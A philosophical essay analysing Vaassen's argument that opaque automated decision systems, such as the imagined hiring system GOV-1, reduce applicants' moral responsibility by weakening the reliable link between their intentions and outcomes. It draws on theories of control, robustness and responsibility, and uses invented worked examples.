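# Moral responsibility and the reliable link between intention and outcome: how opaque systems weaken it

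## The argument, and the terms it depends on

A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it is fitting to praise, blame, credit or fault them for what happened, and not only for having tried. Philosophers disagree about what connection between the person and the outcome this requires. On one view, the person's intention must cause the intended outcome reliably rather than by chance. Automated decision systems now help to select job applicants, inform bail hearings and diagnose patients, often without showing what their decisions depend on. People who cannot see what a decision depends on will struggle to steer it, so on this view they are also less responsible for how it turns out.

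In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Bram Vaassen (2022) imagines a system called GOV-1 that processes every application for a government job. Each applicant fills in a questionnaire, and GOV-1 picks the right candidate more reliably than any team of people, any other algorithm or any combination of the two. Vaassen rules out the usual objections by stipulating that the system is fair, unhappy applicants can demand a second review without AI, the government is accountable for mistakes, and the public trusts the arrangement. It is still unclear, however, how GOV-1 weighs the answers.

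A student who hopes for a government career therefore does not know which skills to acquire. An exchange programme might count for more than high grades. Giving up a role in the student union for an extra mathematics credit might have been a mistake. GOV-1 may even select for traits that look irrelevant to the job, since AI systems detect patterns that people find very hard to see. The student also cannot sensibly weigh the career against a family, friendships or learning the sitar, because nobody has told them what the career would require.

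Vaassen's main conclusion concerns autonomy, by which he means the ability to shape one's life through deliberate action according to one's own plans. He gives three reasons to take the threat seriously. Making a system accurate, fair and trusted does not remove it, and moral philosophers of very different schools agree that autonomy matters. His remaining reason is that whatever undermines a person's autonomy over an outcome generally undermines their responsibility for it too. He gives this one paragraph. Written out in steps, it runs:

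1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if there is a reliable causal connection between their intention to reach or avoid it and their in fact reaching or avoiding it.
2. A person who does not know how to reach a goal has a less reliable connection to it than one who does.
3. People to whom a decision system is opaque do not know how to affect its decisions.
4. So opacity makes the connection between their intentions and the system's decisions less reliable.
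5. So opacity lowers their responsibility for those decisions.

"The link" is short for the connection in step 1, and its reliability is how dependably the intention brings about the intended outcome.

Step 3 is nearly true by definition, given what Vaassen means by opacity. Step 2 is a hedged generalisation that ignorance of the means "generally" makes success less likely. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on step 1, which Vaassen does not argue for, though he cites others who have, including Björnsson and Persson, and Usher. The claim has also received little attention since. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024), a blog post that cites Vaassen's paper, repeats his point about planning ahead but omits the one about the applicant's responsibility.

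Vaassen's argument concerns affected persons, the people about whom a system decides. In GOV-1 these are the applicants. The government is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and an official who follows or checks GOV-1's choices would be a decision-maker. Vaassen discusses decision-makers only in a footnote, which refers to a fuller argument by Baum and colleagues.

### Senses and conditions of responsibility

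The word "responsible" covers several relations, and the argument is about one of them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four. Someone is causally responsible for an event if they were a cause of it, even a minor one. The test is whether what they did was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the event. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation, and its conditions vary with the area of law. In negligence, for instance, the defendant must have breached a duty of care and thereby caused a harm within the scope of that duty.

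They divide moral responsibility further, into attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to a person if it came from their voluntary agency, so that others can reasonably ask for their reasons. The person is also accountable for it if they fell short of a duty or a general standard of care and so deserve resentment or blame.

GOV-1 shows the difference between these senses. A rejected applicant is at least partly causally responsible for the rejection, since different answers on the questionnaire would have led to a different decision. The government answers for errors. Neither fact settles whether the rejection is morally the applicant's fault, or whether a successful applicant deserves credit. In a simpler example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect.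 They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame for it.

Besides causation, philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition requires that the person had the right sort of control over what happened. The epistemic condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the epistemic condition with a case in which John presses a button on a gym wall and starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, blame seems misplaced, unless his ignorance was itself culpable, for example because he works there and threw away the instruction booklet unread. Philosophers disagree about how much he must have foreseen.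 Some require a belief that Mary might break her arm, others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt, and the usual formula requires only that a person could reasonably have foreseen the outcome.

Unlike John, who does not know what his act will do, the applicant does not know which act would achieve what they want. John's ignorance excuses him directly, through the epistemic condition. The applicant's ignorance matters in Vaassen's argument because it reduces their control, since someone who does not know the means to a result has little influence over whether it happens as they intend. This fits best with a minority position described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, on which the epistemic condition is a component of the control condition. The orthodox view keeps the two distinct, and a few philosophers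 deny that there is a separate epistemic condition. Vaassen need not take sides, though, because ignorance can reduce a person's control whether or not it also affects responsibility in its own right.

The standard lists of conditions for moral responsibility do not include reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences and freedom to act. It describes the first as having "some control" over events, but leaves open how dependable that control must be. Carolina Sartorio's principle for outcomes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is even simpler. If a person is responsible for one thing, that thing causes another, and the relevant epistemic conditions hold, then the person is also responsible for the second. An intention that succeeds once in a hundred tries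 can satisfy this principle. Step 1 therefore adds a requirement that needs its own defence.

A case by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why the extra demand is contestable. Dorfman buys arsenic to poison his wife. The chemist is a notorious liar who sells sugar to would-be poisoners, but this time he sells real arsenic, and she dies. Rosen argues that Dorfman's belief that he had arsenic was too poorly grounded to be knowledge, and that this makes him no less blameworthy. But the chemist's habit also makes the plan unreliable, since most people who shop there with Dorfman's intention poison nobody. Either step 1 gives the wrong verdict on Dorfman, or the link has to be measured from the moment he had the real arsenic, when success was likely. Step 1 does not specify which circumstances to hold constant, and the verdict on Dorfman depends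 on that choice.

### What makes a system opaque

Vaassen defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes, and transparent to the extent that the person is. The definition relies on an interventionist account of causal explanation, in which X explains Y if changing X, while leaving the other causes alone, goes along with a change in Y or in the chance of Y. For example, weak reference letters help to explain a candidate's rejection if better letters, with the rest of the application unchanged, would have improved the candidate's chances.

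The clause about leaving other causes alone matters for anyone trying to learn from past decisions. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard example of a barometer, whose readings go together with storms because air pressure drives both. Moving the needle by hand does not bring a storm. An applicant who studies the people GOV-1 has hired has the same problem. Suppose many of them rowed at university because the schools with rowing clubs also teach the languages that GOV-1 rewards. Taking up rowing would not improve the applicant's chances, so a list of successful candidates can leave the system as opaque as before.

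Under this definition, a system can be transparent to people who don't know how it works internally. Vaassen compares this to a volume switch, which a person can understand changes the loudness without knowing anything about the circuitry. Similarly, an applicant could learn how changes in qualifications affect GOV-1's choices without reading any code, and could learn it beforehand, in the form "if I applied this year, I would fail for lack of a degree". For the purposes of the argument, a system is opaque when it leaves people unable to know how to influence its decisions. The argument therefore also applies to human institutions, such as a hiring committee that never reveals what it looks for.

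On Vaassen's definition, opacity comes in degrees, because a person may know some of the factors behind a decision but not others, or understand some decisions but not others. Paul Humphreys, writing earlier about computer simulations, defined a process as opaque to someone at a given time if they do not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Since a single missing element is enough, nearly every modern system is opaque to nearly everyone by that standard, which would make it a poor guide to who has lost control of what. Vaassen's definition concerns information an applicant could use, and some true causal explanations, such as "You got a rejection letter because you applied", don't help an applicant plan.

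In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and distinguishes three kinds. Under shallow opacity, the people a decision concerns do not know how the system reached it, but the institution knows or could find out. Under standard or "black box" opacity, the experts do not know either. Under deep opacity, even the best-informed expert could not know, for example because no one can say in advance what future methods will extract from a body of data. Vaassen does not specify which kind GOV-1 has, but it makes no difference to the applicant, who would be equally unsure about the exchange programme whether the reason was a trade secret or an inscrutable neural network.

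The reason a system is opaque affects the remedy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that talk of black boxes overstates the technical obstacle and that much opacity is deliberate. Organisations defend it by citing trade secrecy or the fear that applicants will game the system. They also point out that disclosure has several audiences with different uses for it: the people a system makes decisions about, the public that wants to check its quality, and competitors. A disclosure that serves one audience may not help another. Published error rates could assure the public that GOV-1 is accurate and fair, but the applicant would still not know what to study.

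### Reliable for whom, and for what

Vaassen uses "reliable" in two senses. GOV-1 is "the most reliable" way to select candidates, but the applicant lacks a "reliable" connection to the result. These claims are consistent because reliability in the sense of step 1 is always relative to a particular person's goal. The government intends to hire the most suitable people, and it does so nearly every time by using GOV-1. An applicant who intends to get a job through the same system succeeds hardly more often than by chance.

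Suppose, with invented figures, that an applicant has time for one of ten kinds of preparation, and that only one kind affects GOV-1's decision, raising the chance of a job from 5 to 60 percent. An applicant who knows which one it is has a 60 percent chance. An applicant who picks blindly has a chance of 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5 percent, including the 5 percent they would have had without preparing. GOV-1 can be just as good at finding the best candidate in both situations, so its accuracy does not measure how reliable the link is between an applicant's intention and the outcome.

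A high rate of success does not establish a link either, since the outcome has to come about because of the intention. If GOV-1 would choose a gifted linguist whatever she did, she will get the job every time she wants it, but her wanting it contributes nothing to the outcome.

Whether an opaque system is reliable depends on the goal as much as on the person. An applicant who only wants an accurate assessment can count on GOV-1 to deliver one. A minister who wants more recruits from rural districts may get no help from that accuracy, and because the system is opaque, the minister has to guess what to change. A general claim that an opaque system is reliable or unreliable is therefore incomplete until someone adds whose intention is at stake and what its goal is.

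### "Requires" and "varies with"

Step 1 says that responsibility requires a reliable link, but it does not follow that more opacity means less responsibility, as step 5 claims. Suppose reliability is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and responsibility requires at least 0.5. Opacity that lowers a person's reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 then leaves their responsibility intact, while a smaller drop from 0.6 to 0.4 removes it entirely. Getting from step 4 to step 5 in general requires the further claim that every loss of reliability brings some loss of responsibility.

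Vaassen's wording allows both a categorical and a graded reading. He writes that responsibility "requires" a reliable connection, but also that opacity "undermines" responsibility and that autonomy "strongly correlates" with it, and he defines opacity by degrees. The graded reading suits his conclusion better. It also fits Porter and colleagues' observation that whether a particular person had enough choice and understanding to be blamed for a failure is often a matter of degree. Müller's view is categorical: people under shallow opacity have no control over the output and "thus are not responsible" for it. That conclusion is safe where people have no control at all, but GOV-1's applicants have a little, since they can fill in the form carefully and guess the rest.

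Each reading has a drawback. A strict requirement with a threshold anywhere near the middle of the scale would deny credit to most people who win a competitive post under fully published criteria, because most people who try for such posts fail. A threshold just above zero makes the requirement easy to accept, but GOV-1's applicants probably meet it. The graded reading avoids both problems but commits its defender to more. One clear case of full responsibility with almost no reliability, as Dorfman may be, is enough to refute the requirement. A case of two people who differ only in reliability but are equally responsible for what happened would also refute the graded claim.

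## The view that responsibility rises with the reliability of the link

Vaassen leaves the argument for requiring a reliable link to others. That argument starts from cases where a person acts on an intention and gets exactly what they intended, but with so much luck that it may seem wrong to say they did it.

### Success by luck

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a man who means to spill his glass as a signal for his confederates to begin a robbery. The thought makes him so nervous that his hand shakes and the glass spills. His intention caused the spill, but he did not spill the glass intentionally. Philosophers call this deviant causation, because the intention causes the outcome in the wrong way. Ezio Di Nucci notes that Donald Davidson, who explained actions by the desires and beliefs behind them, admitted that such cases hinder any attempt to give sufficient conditions for intentional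 action.

In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd sorts these cases by where the causal chain goes wrong. In basic deviance, as with the nervous accomplice, it goes wrong between the intention and the movement. In consequential deviance, it goes wrong after the movement. In an example of Davidson's, Jones shoots at a man and misses, but the noise startles a herd of pigs, which trample the man to death. Jones's intention led to the death he wanted, but he did not kill the man intentionally.

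Neither man had a dependable way of getting what he wanted, because shaking hands seldom spill a glass at the right moment and missed shots seldom kill anyone. *Intentional Action* (1994), by Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, requires that a person who acts intentionally succeed through suitably reliable skill or control. On this view, a novice who hits the bullseye with a first dart did not hit it intentionally, although a professional with the same aim would have. The cognitive scientist Tadeg Quillien found that ordinary judgements follow a similar pattern. When people deny that someone brought about a lucky outcome intentionally, they also deny that it happened because the person wanted it, so they seem to see luck as weakening the causal link itself.

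Shepherd measures a person's control over a result by holding their intention fixed, varying the circumstances, and taking the proportion of trials in which they succeed. His example is Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. If the ball arrived one mile an hour faster or an inch higher, or his muscles were a little more tired, Frankie would almost never hit a home run, so his degree of control is close to zero. A darts player who aims at the bullseye a hundred times and hits it 11 times has a degree of control of 0.11. The same player may land 46 darts within an inch of the bullseye and 82 within five inches, so a person can have little control over one result and a good deal over a less demanding one.

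This measure also deals with the deviant cases. For Shepherd, a result is an exercise of control only if it came about by the causal route that normally produces the person's successes, which rules out succeeding by trembling or by startling pigs. However, the success rate depends on which circumstances are included in the set. An amateur who plays darts well in his own pub with his own darts may play badly anywhere else. Shepherd asks for a large and "well-selected" set and describes several useful ones, including some that hold the surroundings constant and others that vary them. He accepts using different sets for different questions, but anyone who wants to tie responsibility to control will have to say which set counts.

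People can also be responsible for things they did not do intentionally. A drunk driver who runs someone over, for example, is to blame for it. Shepherd's own claim about responsibility is only that a being with no control over anything cannot act responsibly. This does not imply that more control over an outcome always brings more responsibility for it. A defender of step 1 needs a theory of responsibility for outcomes to show that.

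### Sensitive and insensitive causes

One such theory grew out of work on causation. In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, Woodward (2006) argued that causal relationships differ in how much they depend on surrounding circumstances. A causal claim is sensitive if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail in somewhat different ones, and insensitive to the extent that it would hold across many such changes.

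Woodward takes his main contrast from David Lewis. Lewis writes a strong letter of recommendation that wins someone a job. The candidate who would otherwise have got it takes a job elsewhere, people meet and marry differently, and eventually someone is born who would not otherwise have existed, and who later dies. The death would not have happened without the letter, but it also would not have happened if a great-grandfather had left a bar a little earlier one evening. By contrast, a point-blank shot through the heart would kill the victim in all but very unusual circumstances.

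A statement such as "the letter caused the death" implies two conditional claims. The first is that if Lewis wrote the letter, the death would follow, and the second is that if he did not write it, the death would not follow. Woodward argues that what matters most is how easily the first claim would fail. The second claim is fairly secure, because without the letter the person who died would almost certainly not have been born. The first is less secure, because Lewis could have written the same letter in slightly different circumstances and the person would not have existed.

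Far-fetched changes in circumstance count for little in judging how sensitive a cause is, and people tend to treat adding something to a situation as a bigger change than taking something away. A thrown rock is not a sensitive cause of a bottle's breaking just because someone could have put a steel barrier in front of the bottle. Changes in other people's choices matter especially. Suppose you fail to send ten dollars to a famine charity, and someone starves whom the money would have saved. Your omission is a sensitive cause of the death because the death also depended on how much aid a dictator stole, on a war that disrupted the food supply and on how the charity divided its funds.

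Woodward writes about how people judge causes and says little about responsibility. But in a footnote on the British naval blockade of 1919, which starved many German civilians, he suggests that we would hold the British less responsible if the connection between the blockade and the deaths had been more sensitive. He also links insensitivity with control, because insensitive causes protect a plan against circumstances that the planner can't see or alter. A would-be murderer, for example, may not know the victim's diet or medical condition and cannot change them. A poison that kills regardless of diet is then a better choice than one that needs special conditions, even if the second poison is deadlier when those conditions hold.

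Woodward points out that whether a causal relationship is sensitive does not depend on what anyone knows. A poison that works regardless of what the victim eats does so whether or not the poisoner knows this.

### Degrees of responsibility

Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, builds a theory of responsibility on Woodward's distinction. He calls insensitive causes robust, and defines robustness as the degree to which an action would still bring about its effect if background circumstances were different.

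Usher begins with what it is to control an action. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explained control as responsiveness to reasons. Roughly, a driver controls her right turn if the process that led her to turn right would have led her elsewhere, given a strong enough reason. Usher looks instead at her ability to complete the turn when something gets in the way, for example by steering round an obstacle. He calls this teleological, or goal-directed, control and illustrates it with a comparison from William James. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet press against a card placed in their way, whereas Romeo climbs over a wall that separates him from Juliet.

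Usher thinks that intending something already involves a little of this control. It would be reasonable to doubt that a gunman who fired at a victim meant to kill anyone if he would not have fired had the victim worn a different shirt, or would not have moved the gun had the victim stepped to the left.

Usher's central principle, RC1, is that a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome of their action depends on how robust the causal chain is from their intention and beliefs to that outcome. Usher measures robustness by considering nearby possible worlds, which are ways things might have gone if the action had been the same but the background circumstances slightly different. Robustness is the share of these worlds in which the effect still occurs or, alternatively, the distance from the actual world to the nearest world without the effect. For example, a shot to the heart kills in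 nearly all nearby worlds, while a shot to the leg kills only in those where no emergency help arrives.

Usher then compares three people who each want B dead:

- One shoots B in the heart.
- One lets B escape through a dangerous jungle, where the death rate is 10 percent, and B dies there.
- One shoots B again and again until B is certainly dead.

Usher judges that the person who kept shooting is more responsible for the death than the one who fired a single shot, who is in turn more responsible than the one who relied on the jungle. The death in the jungle depended heavily on which animals were nearby and what B had to defend himself with, so luck reduces responsibility for it. Usher says the same about credit. A footballer who dribbles past defenders and scores deserves more credit than one who scores because the ball bounces off her back, since almost any change in the ball's path would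 have prevented the lucky goal.

Usher measures the chain's reliability only from the intention onward. Someone who is torn about whether to shoot, and then does, might easily have decided otherwise, so the chain from their earlier, conflicting desires to the death is fragile. Usher leaves those desires out because he believes that being torn does not make the killer less responsible.

RC1 covers only the causal part of responsibility. A person with paranoid schizophrenia who plans a murder because voices have told them to save the world may cause the death very robustly, but Usher does not consider them morally responsible. He also requires an intact capacity for practical reasoning, which includes recognising reasons, foreseeing consequences and suppressing impulses that conflict with one's reasoning. The action must also serve the person's deeper concerns or long-standing policies, which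 excludes people acting from an addiction or phobia that they do not endorse. Only people who meet these requirements can be responsible, to a degree that depends on robustness.

The theory gains some support from its handling of manipulation. In a series of cases by Derk Pereboom, Professor Plum murders someone for selfish reasons. In one version, neuroscientists steer his reasoning throughout his life. In another, his home and community trained him to be selfish, and in the last, he grew up normally in a world where physical laws determine everything. Pereboom challenges his opponents to say where in the series Plum becomes responsible. Usher replies that the neuroscientists stand ready to correct Plum whenever he strays, so they would have made him selfish in many different circumstances. The robust chain therefore runs back through Plum to them, which reduces his responsibility. In the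 normal upbringing, many influences happened to combine, and a small change in any of them might have produced a different man, so Plum is the earliest robust source of the murder. RC1 applies the same measure to manipulation as to jungles, which counts in its favour.

However, the jungle case is weaker evidence than it looks. The person who sends B into the jungle also gives B a 90 percent chance of survival, acts less directly than the gunman, and leaves the killing to something else. Any of these differences might explain why that person seems less responsible.

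### Robustness and probability raising

Robustness is easy to confuse with probability raising, which is how much more likely an action makes an outcome. In an invented example, nobody recovers from a certain illness without treatment, and half of all patients carry a particular gene. Drug A cures 60 percent of patients whether or not they carry the gene, while drug B cures all the carriers and 20 percent of everyone else. The difference in B's cure rates between the two groups matters most here, because it separates robustness from probability raising.

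| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Drug B | 100% | 20% | 60% |

A doctor who cannot test for the gene raises a patient's chance of recovery by 60 percentage points with either drug. But drug A's effect is more robust, because it does not depend on the patient's genes. A doctor who cures someone with drug A deserves more credit than one who does it with drug B if robustness determines responsibility, but the same credit if responsibility is determined by how much the doctor raised the chance of recovery. Grinfeld and colleagues, whom Vaassen also cites, have tested in experiments whether people's judgements follow robustness.

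Usher's own measures do not separate the drugs as one would expect. If the patient carries the gene in half of the nearby worlds, either drug cures the patient in 60 percent of them, and the share of worlds is just an average success rate. If the patient carries the gene in all of them, drug B cures the patient in 100 percent and drug A in only 60 percent. By this measure, a doctor who happened to treat a carrier would be more responsible for the cure if she had used drug B, the fragile one. Drug B also does better for a carrier on the distance to the nearest failure, because the cure would fail only if the patient's genes were different. Drug A is more robust because its success rate is the same whether or not the patient carries the gene, and a single share of worlds does not measure this consistency.

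Vaassen's argument may need only the average success rate. His step 2 is that people who do not know how to reach a goal are less likely to reach it. It doesn't matter to the argument whether an applicant's slim chance is the same in all circumstances or high in a few and zero in the rest. The drug example therefore raises a problem for using work on robustness to support step 1. A finding that steadiness affects responsibility when success rates are equal would not show that responsibility falls when the success rate does.

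### Responsibility as explanation

Two of the works that Vaassen cites approach responsibility from another direction. Björnsson and Persson, in *The Explanatory Component of Moral Responsibility*, propose that judging someone responsible for an event is a way of explaining the event. Their Explanation Hypothesis is about a person's "motivational structures", which include values, preferences, priorities and emotional habits. People take someone to be morally responsible for an event to the extent that they think the following conditions hold:

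1. Motives of this type are commonly a significant part of the explanation of outcomes of this type. Mr Black, who is obsessed with people who like plaid vests, stalks Mr Green because Mr Green likes them. Mr Green is not responsible for the stalking, since a taste in clothes does not normally explain such things.
2. Motives of this type tend to respond in the right way when others hold people responsible for such outcomes. Carelessness usually does, and a phobia usually does not.
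3. In the case at hand, the person's motives are a significant part of the explanation, in line with the general pattern.

A "significant" explanation picks out what is surprising or interesting and leaves the rest in the background. Björnsson and Persson imagine a bank clerk who hands over money because robbers threaten to dump rotten vegetables on the clerk's windscreen. The clerk's priorities help explain the bank's loss. If the robbers instead threaten to kill the clerk and some customers, almost anyone would comply, so the clerk's priorities no longer seem to explain much and the clerk seems less responsible.

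Ignorance works in a similar way. A police officer who fails to stop a robbery because she doesn't notice it happening behind her is not responsible for its success, because her motives don't explain why it succeeded. But if she missed it because she was listening to the dog-racing results on duty, her priorities explain her ignorance, and she seems at least somewhat responsible.

Björnsson and Persson also suggest that people judge this way because praise and blame help to shape motives, and work best when directed at motives that regularly lead to the outcomes in question. In their companion paper, *A Unified Empirical Account of Responsibility Judgments*, they add that the motives must be morally significant. They also observe that people do not blame motives that happen to do harm once through a "wayward" causal chain. So far this agrees with step 1, which also denies responsibility for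 freak successes.

It does not establish step 1, though. Björnsson and Persson state that their hypothesis describes how people judge responsibility and leaves open how they ought to judge it. People might be wrong to track reliability.

The hypothesis also does not require a high success rate. Suppose someone posts poisoned chocolates to an enemy whose staff intercept 49 out of 50 such parcels, but this one gets through. The plan had only a 2 percent chance of working, yet all of the conditions hold, because malice is a common explanation of poisonings, blame can affect malice, and the victim died because the sender wanted them dead. The sender's malice stays in the foreground even if the staff's failure to spot the parcel is more surprising, since nobody who asked why the victim died would be satisfied with an answer that left out the poisoner. Björnsson and Persson reason back from an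 outcome to the motives that usually explain it, while reliability is how often an intention produces the outcome. A motive can therefore be the usual explanation of an outcome even when most attempts to bring it about fail.

Usher is therefore the only one of Vaassen's sources to defend a claim about responsibility itself rather than how people judge it. RC1 is a claim about degrees of responsibility, and Usher does not say how much robustness a person needs to be responsible at all. The person who sends B into the jungle keeps some responsibility for the death even with a success rate of 10 percent. In the invented figures for GOV-1, an applicant who guesses blindly what the system rewards has a 10.5 percent chance of a job. If the cases are comparable, opacity would reduce that applicant's responsibility without removing it, but the link between intention and outcome is unreliable for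 different reasons in the two cases.

### From intention to action, and from action to outcome

The link in step 1 has two parts. The intention has to lead to a suitable action, and the action has to lead to the intended outcome. In the nervous accomplice's case, the first part fails before he has done anything. Jones aims and fires as he meant to, and the problem arises between his action and the outcome. In the jungle case, too, the would-be killer does exactly what they planned, and only what follows is uncertain.

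Not knowing how to bring about an outcome weakens the connection between intention and action. In the GOV-1 example, an applicant has time for one of ten kinds of preparation, and only one of them, say learning languages, raises the chance of a job from 5 to 60 percent. Ana knows this and studies languages. Ben doesn't know which kind helps, so he chooses at random, happens to choose languages, and studies just as hard. GOV-1 hires them both.

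| | Ana, who knows | Ben, who guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the intention leads to the right preparation | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of a job after that preparation | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of a job, measured from the intention | 60% | 10.5% |

Usher's measure of robustness holds the action fixed. If Ana and Ben both study languages in all the nearby worlds, they get the job in the same share of them, so by this measure they are equally responsible for being hired. Woodward's account gives the same result, because sensitivity does not depend on knowledge and GOV-1 rewards languages as dependably for Ben as for Ana. Opacity therefore does not affect the half of the link that runs from action to outcome. A system like GOV-1 might even strengthen it, because a hiring committee could change its mind, and Woodward gives special weight to dependence on other people's choices.

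To capture Ben's disadvantage, a measure must hold the intention fixed and let the action vary. Usher has his own reason to do this, because teleological control is the ability to change one's action to reach the same goal, and holding the action fixed would leave that ability out. When the gunman adjusts his aim because the victim has moved, his action differs slightly between worlds, but his intention stays the same.

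Even then, the result depends on which intention one starts from. Ben first intends to get a government job and later intends to study languages in order to get it. Measured from the later intention, his link to the job is as reliable as Ana's. RC1 seems to favour the later starting point, because it includes beliefs as well as intentions, and by then Ben has settled on the idea that languages are worth a try. Usher's treatment of torn decisions also supports the later starting point. He ignores how easily a person might have decided differently, and Ben's random pick came before his decision to study languages. A defender of step 1 could answer that a torn person has not yet settled on a goal, whereas Ben had his goal all along and was only choosing a means. That distinction is reasonable, but Usher does not draw it.

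Shepherd makes it easier to start from the goal. He notes that a professional darts player and a casual one may both want to hit a triple twenty, but the professional will have a more detailed plan. To compare them fairly, he measures how often each achieves the goal when they try, whatever their plan. Applied to job seekers, this measure covers both halves of the link, so Ben's random choice counts against him.

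A test that holds GOV-1's criteria fixed does not exclude every lucky guesser. Suppose Carl has an unfounded but unshakeable conviction that governments want linguists. He would study languages in nearly any circumstances, so he succeeds as often as Ana under GOV-1's actual criteria. Yet he understands the system no better than Ben does. To distinguish Carl from Ana, the test must vary the criteria as well. If GOV-1 had rewarded mathematics, Ana would have studied mathematics, provided that her source would have told her about it, whereas Carl would still have studied languages.

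This is probably the best version of step 1. People who can find out what a decision depends on have a connection to the outcome that would hold even if the criteria changed. Those who face an opaque system lack such a connection, even when they happen to do the right thing.

None of the examples from Usher or Shepherd tests that version directly. Usher's killers all know what they are doing and differ in what happens next, while Frankie and the nervous accomplice fail in the execution. Someone who opens a safe by dialling a random combination is a closer case. It would be odd to credit them with skill at opening it, and Mele and Moser's requirement explains why. Ben's case is less clear, since he worked to learn the languages and got the job because he knew them.

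Blame raises more problems for this view than credit does. Dorfman, the poisoner whose chemist usually sells sugar instead of arsenic, was lucky in his means, much as Ben was. If we measure reliability from the action, Dorfman is as responsible as any other poisoner and Ben is as responsible as Ana, so ignorance of the means makes no difference. If we measure it from the intention, Ben deserves less credit than Ana, but Dorfman also deserves less blame than a poisoner with a reliable chemist. To give Ben less credit and still blame Dorfman in full, we need a reason besides reliability. Perhaps luck reduces credit more than blame, or perhaps blame depends on quality of will, the degree of care or disregard for others that a person's conduct shows.

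## Why people judged by an opaque system are less responsible for the result

Step 2 of Vaassen's argument is that people who don't know how to reach a goal are less reliably connected to it than people who do. For someone judged by a system, how much reliability is lost depends on exactly what they don't know and what they could do about it if they knew.

### What knowledge of the criteria is worth

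In an invented example, a job applicant has time before applying to improve two of five qualities: languages, mathematics, public speaking, management experience and time abroad. The system hires only people who have improved both languages and management experience. Applicants carry out their chosen plan 80 percent of the time, and the rest of the time they fail for reasons such as illness or running out of money.

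Five qualities make ten possible pairs. An applicant who knows nothing about the criteria picks the right pair one time in ten, so the chance of getting a job is 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percent. An applicant who knows only that languages count must guess the second quality from the other four, so the chance is 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 percent. An applicant who knows both qualities has an 80 percent chance.

Learning that languages count therefore raises the applicant's chance by 12 percentage points, and learning that management counts too raises it by another 60. A system that discloses half of its criteria can leave people much closer to ignorance than to control. Knowing what doesn't count can help more than knowing one of the two criteria. An applicant who has ruled out mathematics and public speaking has three pairs left and a chance of about 27 percent. Finding the right combination is also difficult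 in practice. Cofone and Strandburg point out that people facing a complex system often can't tell which set of changes would help, if any would, and that making several changes together is expensive.

People with enough time and money can make up for not knowing which qualities count. An applicant who could improve four of the five qualities, with the same 80 percent chance of carrying out the plan, would cover six of the ten possible pairs and have a 48 percent chance of success without knowing which pair mattered. Improving all five would raise that to the full 80 percent. Opacity therefore weakens the link between intention and outcome most for people who lack the time or money to prepare for everything.

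A high chance of success does not establish a reliable link between intention and outcome, as with the gifted linguist whom GOV-1 would have hired anyway. An attempt contributes only the difference between the chance of success with trying and the chance without it. In the example so far, the chance without trying is zero. Suppose instead that a system hires everyone with the right pair and, because of a staff shortage, 90 percent of everyone else.

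| What the applicant knows | Strict system: chance of a job | Generous system: chance of a job | Generous system: chance added by trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither quality | 8% | 90.8% | 0.8 points |
| One quality | 20% | 92% | 2 points |
| Both qualities | 80% | 98% | 8 points |

Trying raises an uninformed applicant's chance of getting a job from the generous system by less than one percentage point, because the applicant would nearly always get it anyway. A fully informed applicant to the strict system gets the job less often, 80 percent of the time, but would never get it without trying.

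The subtraction describes attempts in general, not any single success. The strict system hires nobody without the right pair, so even a lucky guesser got the job because of what they did. If the guesser still deserves less credit than an informed colleague, the reason must be that such preparation seldom works, which is the contested claim in step 1. The generous system is an easier case. Of a thousand uninformed applicants, about 908 get jobs, and 828 of those never acquired the right pair. Even a theory that ignores reliability can deny those 828 credit, because their preparation did not cause their success.

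### When ignorance of the means does not matter

Step 2 has exceptions. If the hidden criteria are the ones any sensible applicant would guess, people who know nothing about the system do as well as people who know everything about it. This is more likely when the system is accurate, because, as Cofone and Strandburg argue, a measure that closely tracks what the decision-maker cares about usually has some causal connection with it. People who become better at the job will then tend to score better, however the score works. A sensible applicant is also better placed than Carl, who was convinced for no reason that governments want linguists, because a sensible applicant would change plans if the job visibly changed. But common sense doesn't help if applicants don't know what makes someone good at the job, or if the system relies on traits that look irrelevant, as GOV-1 might.

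People can also learn by trying again. Suppose the applicant can apply to the strict system every year with a different pair, and old skills lapse as new ones replace them. The chance of having got the job is 40 percent after five years and 80 percent after ten. This works only if the criteria stay the same and the applicant can keep applying for that long. Applicants may also learn very little from repeated attempts without feedback. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* describes Derek Mobley, who is suing the hiring-software company Workday. He applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform over seven years and was rejected within minutes each time. Different employers may have wanted different things, so he could not necessarily learn from even a hundred rejections what any one of them would have accepted.

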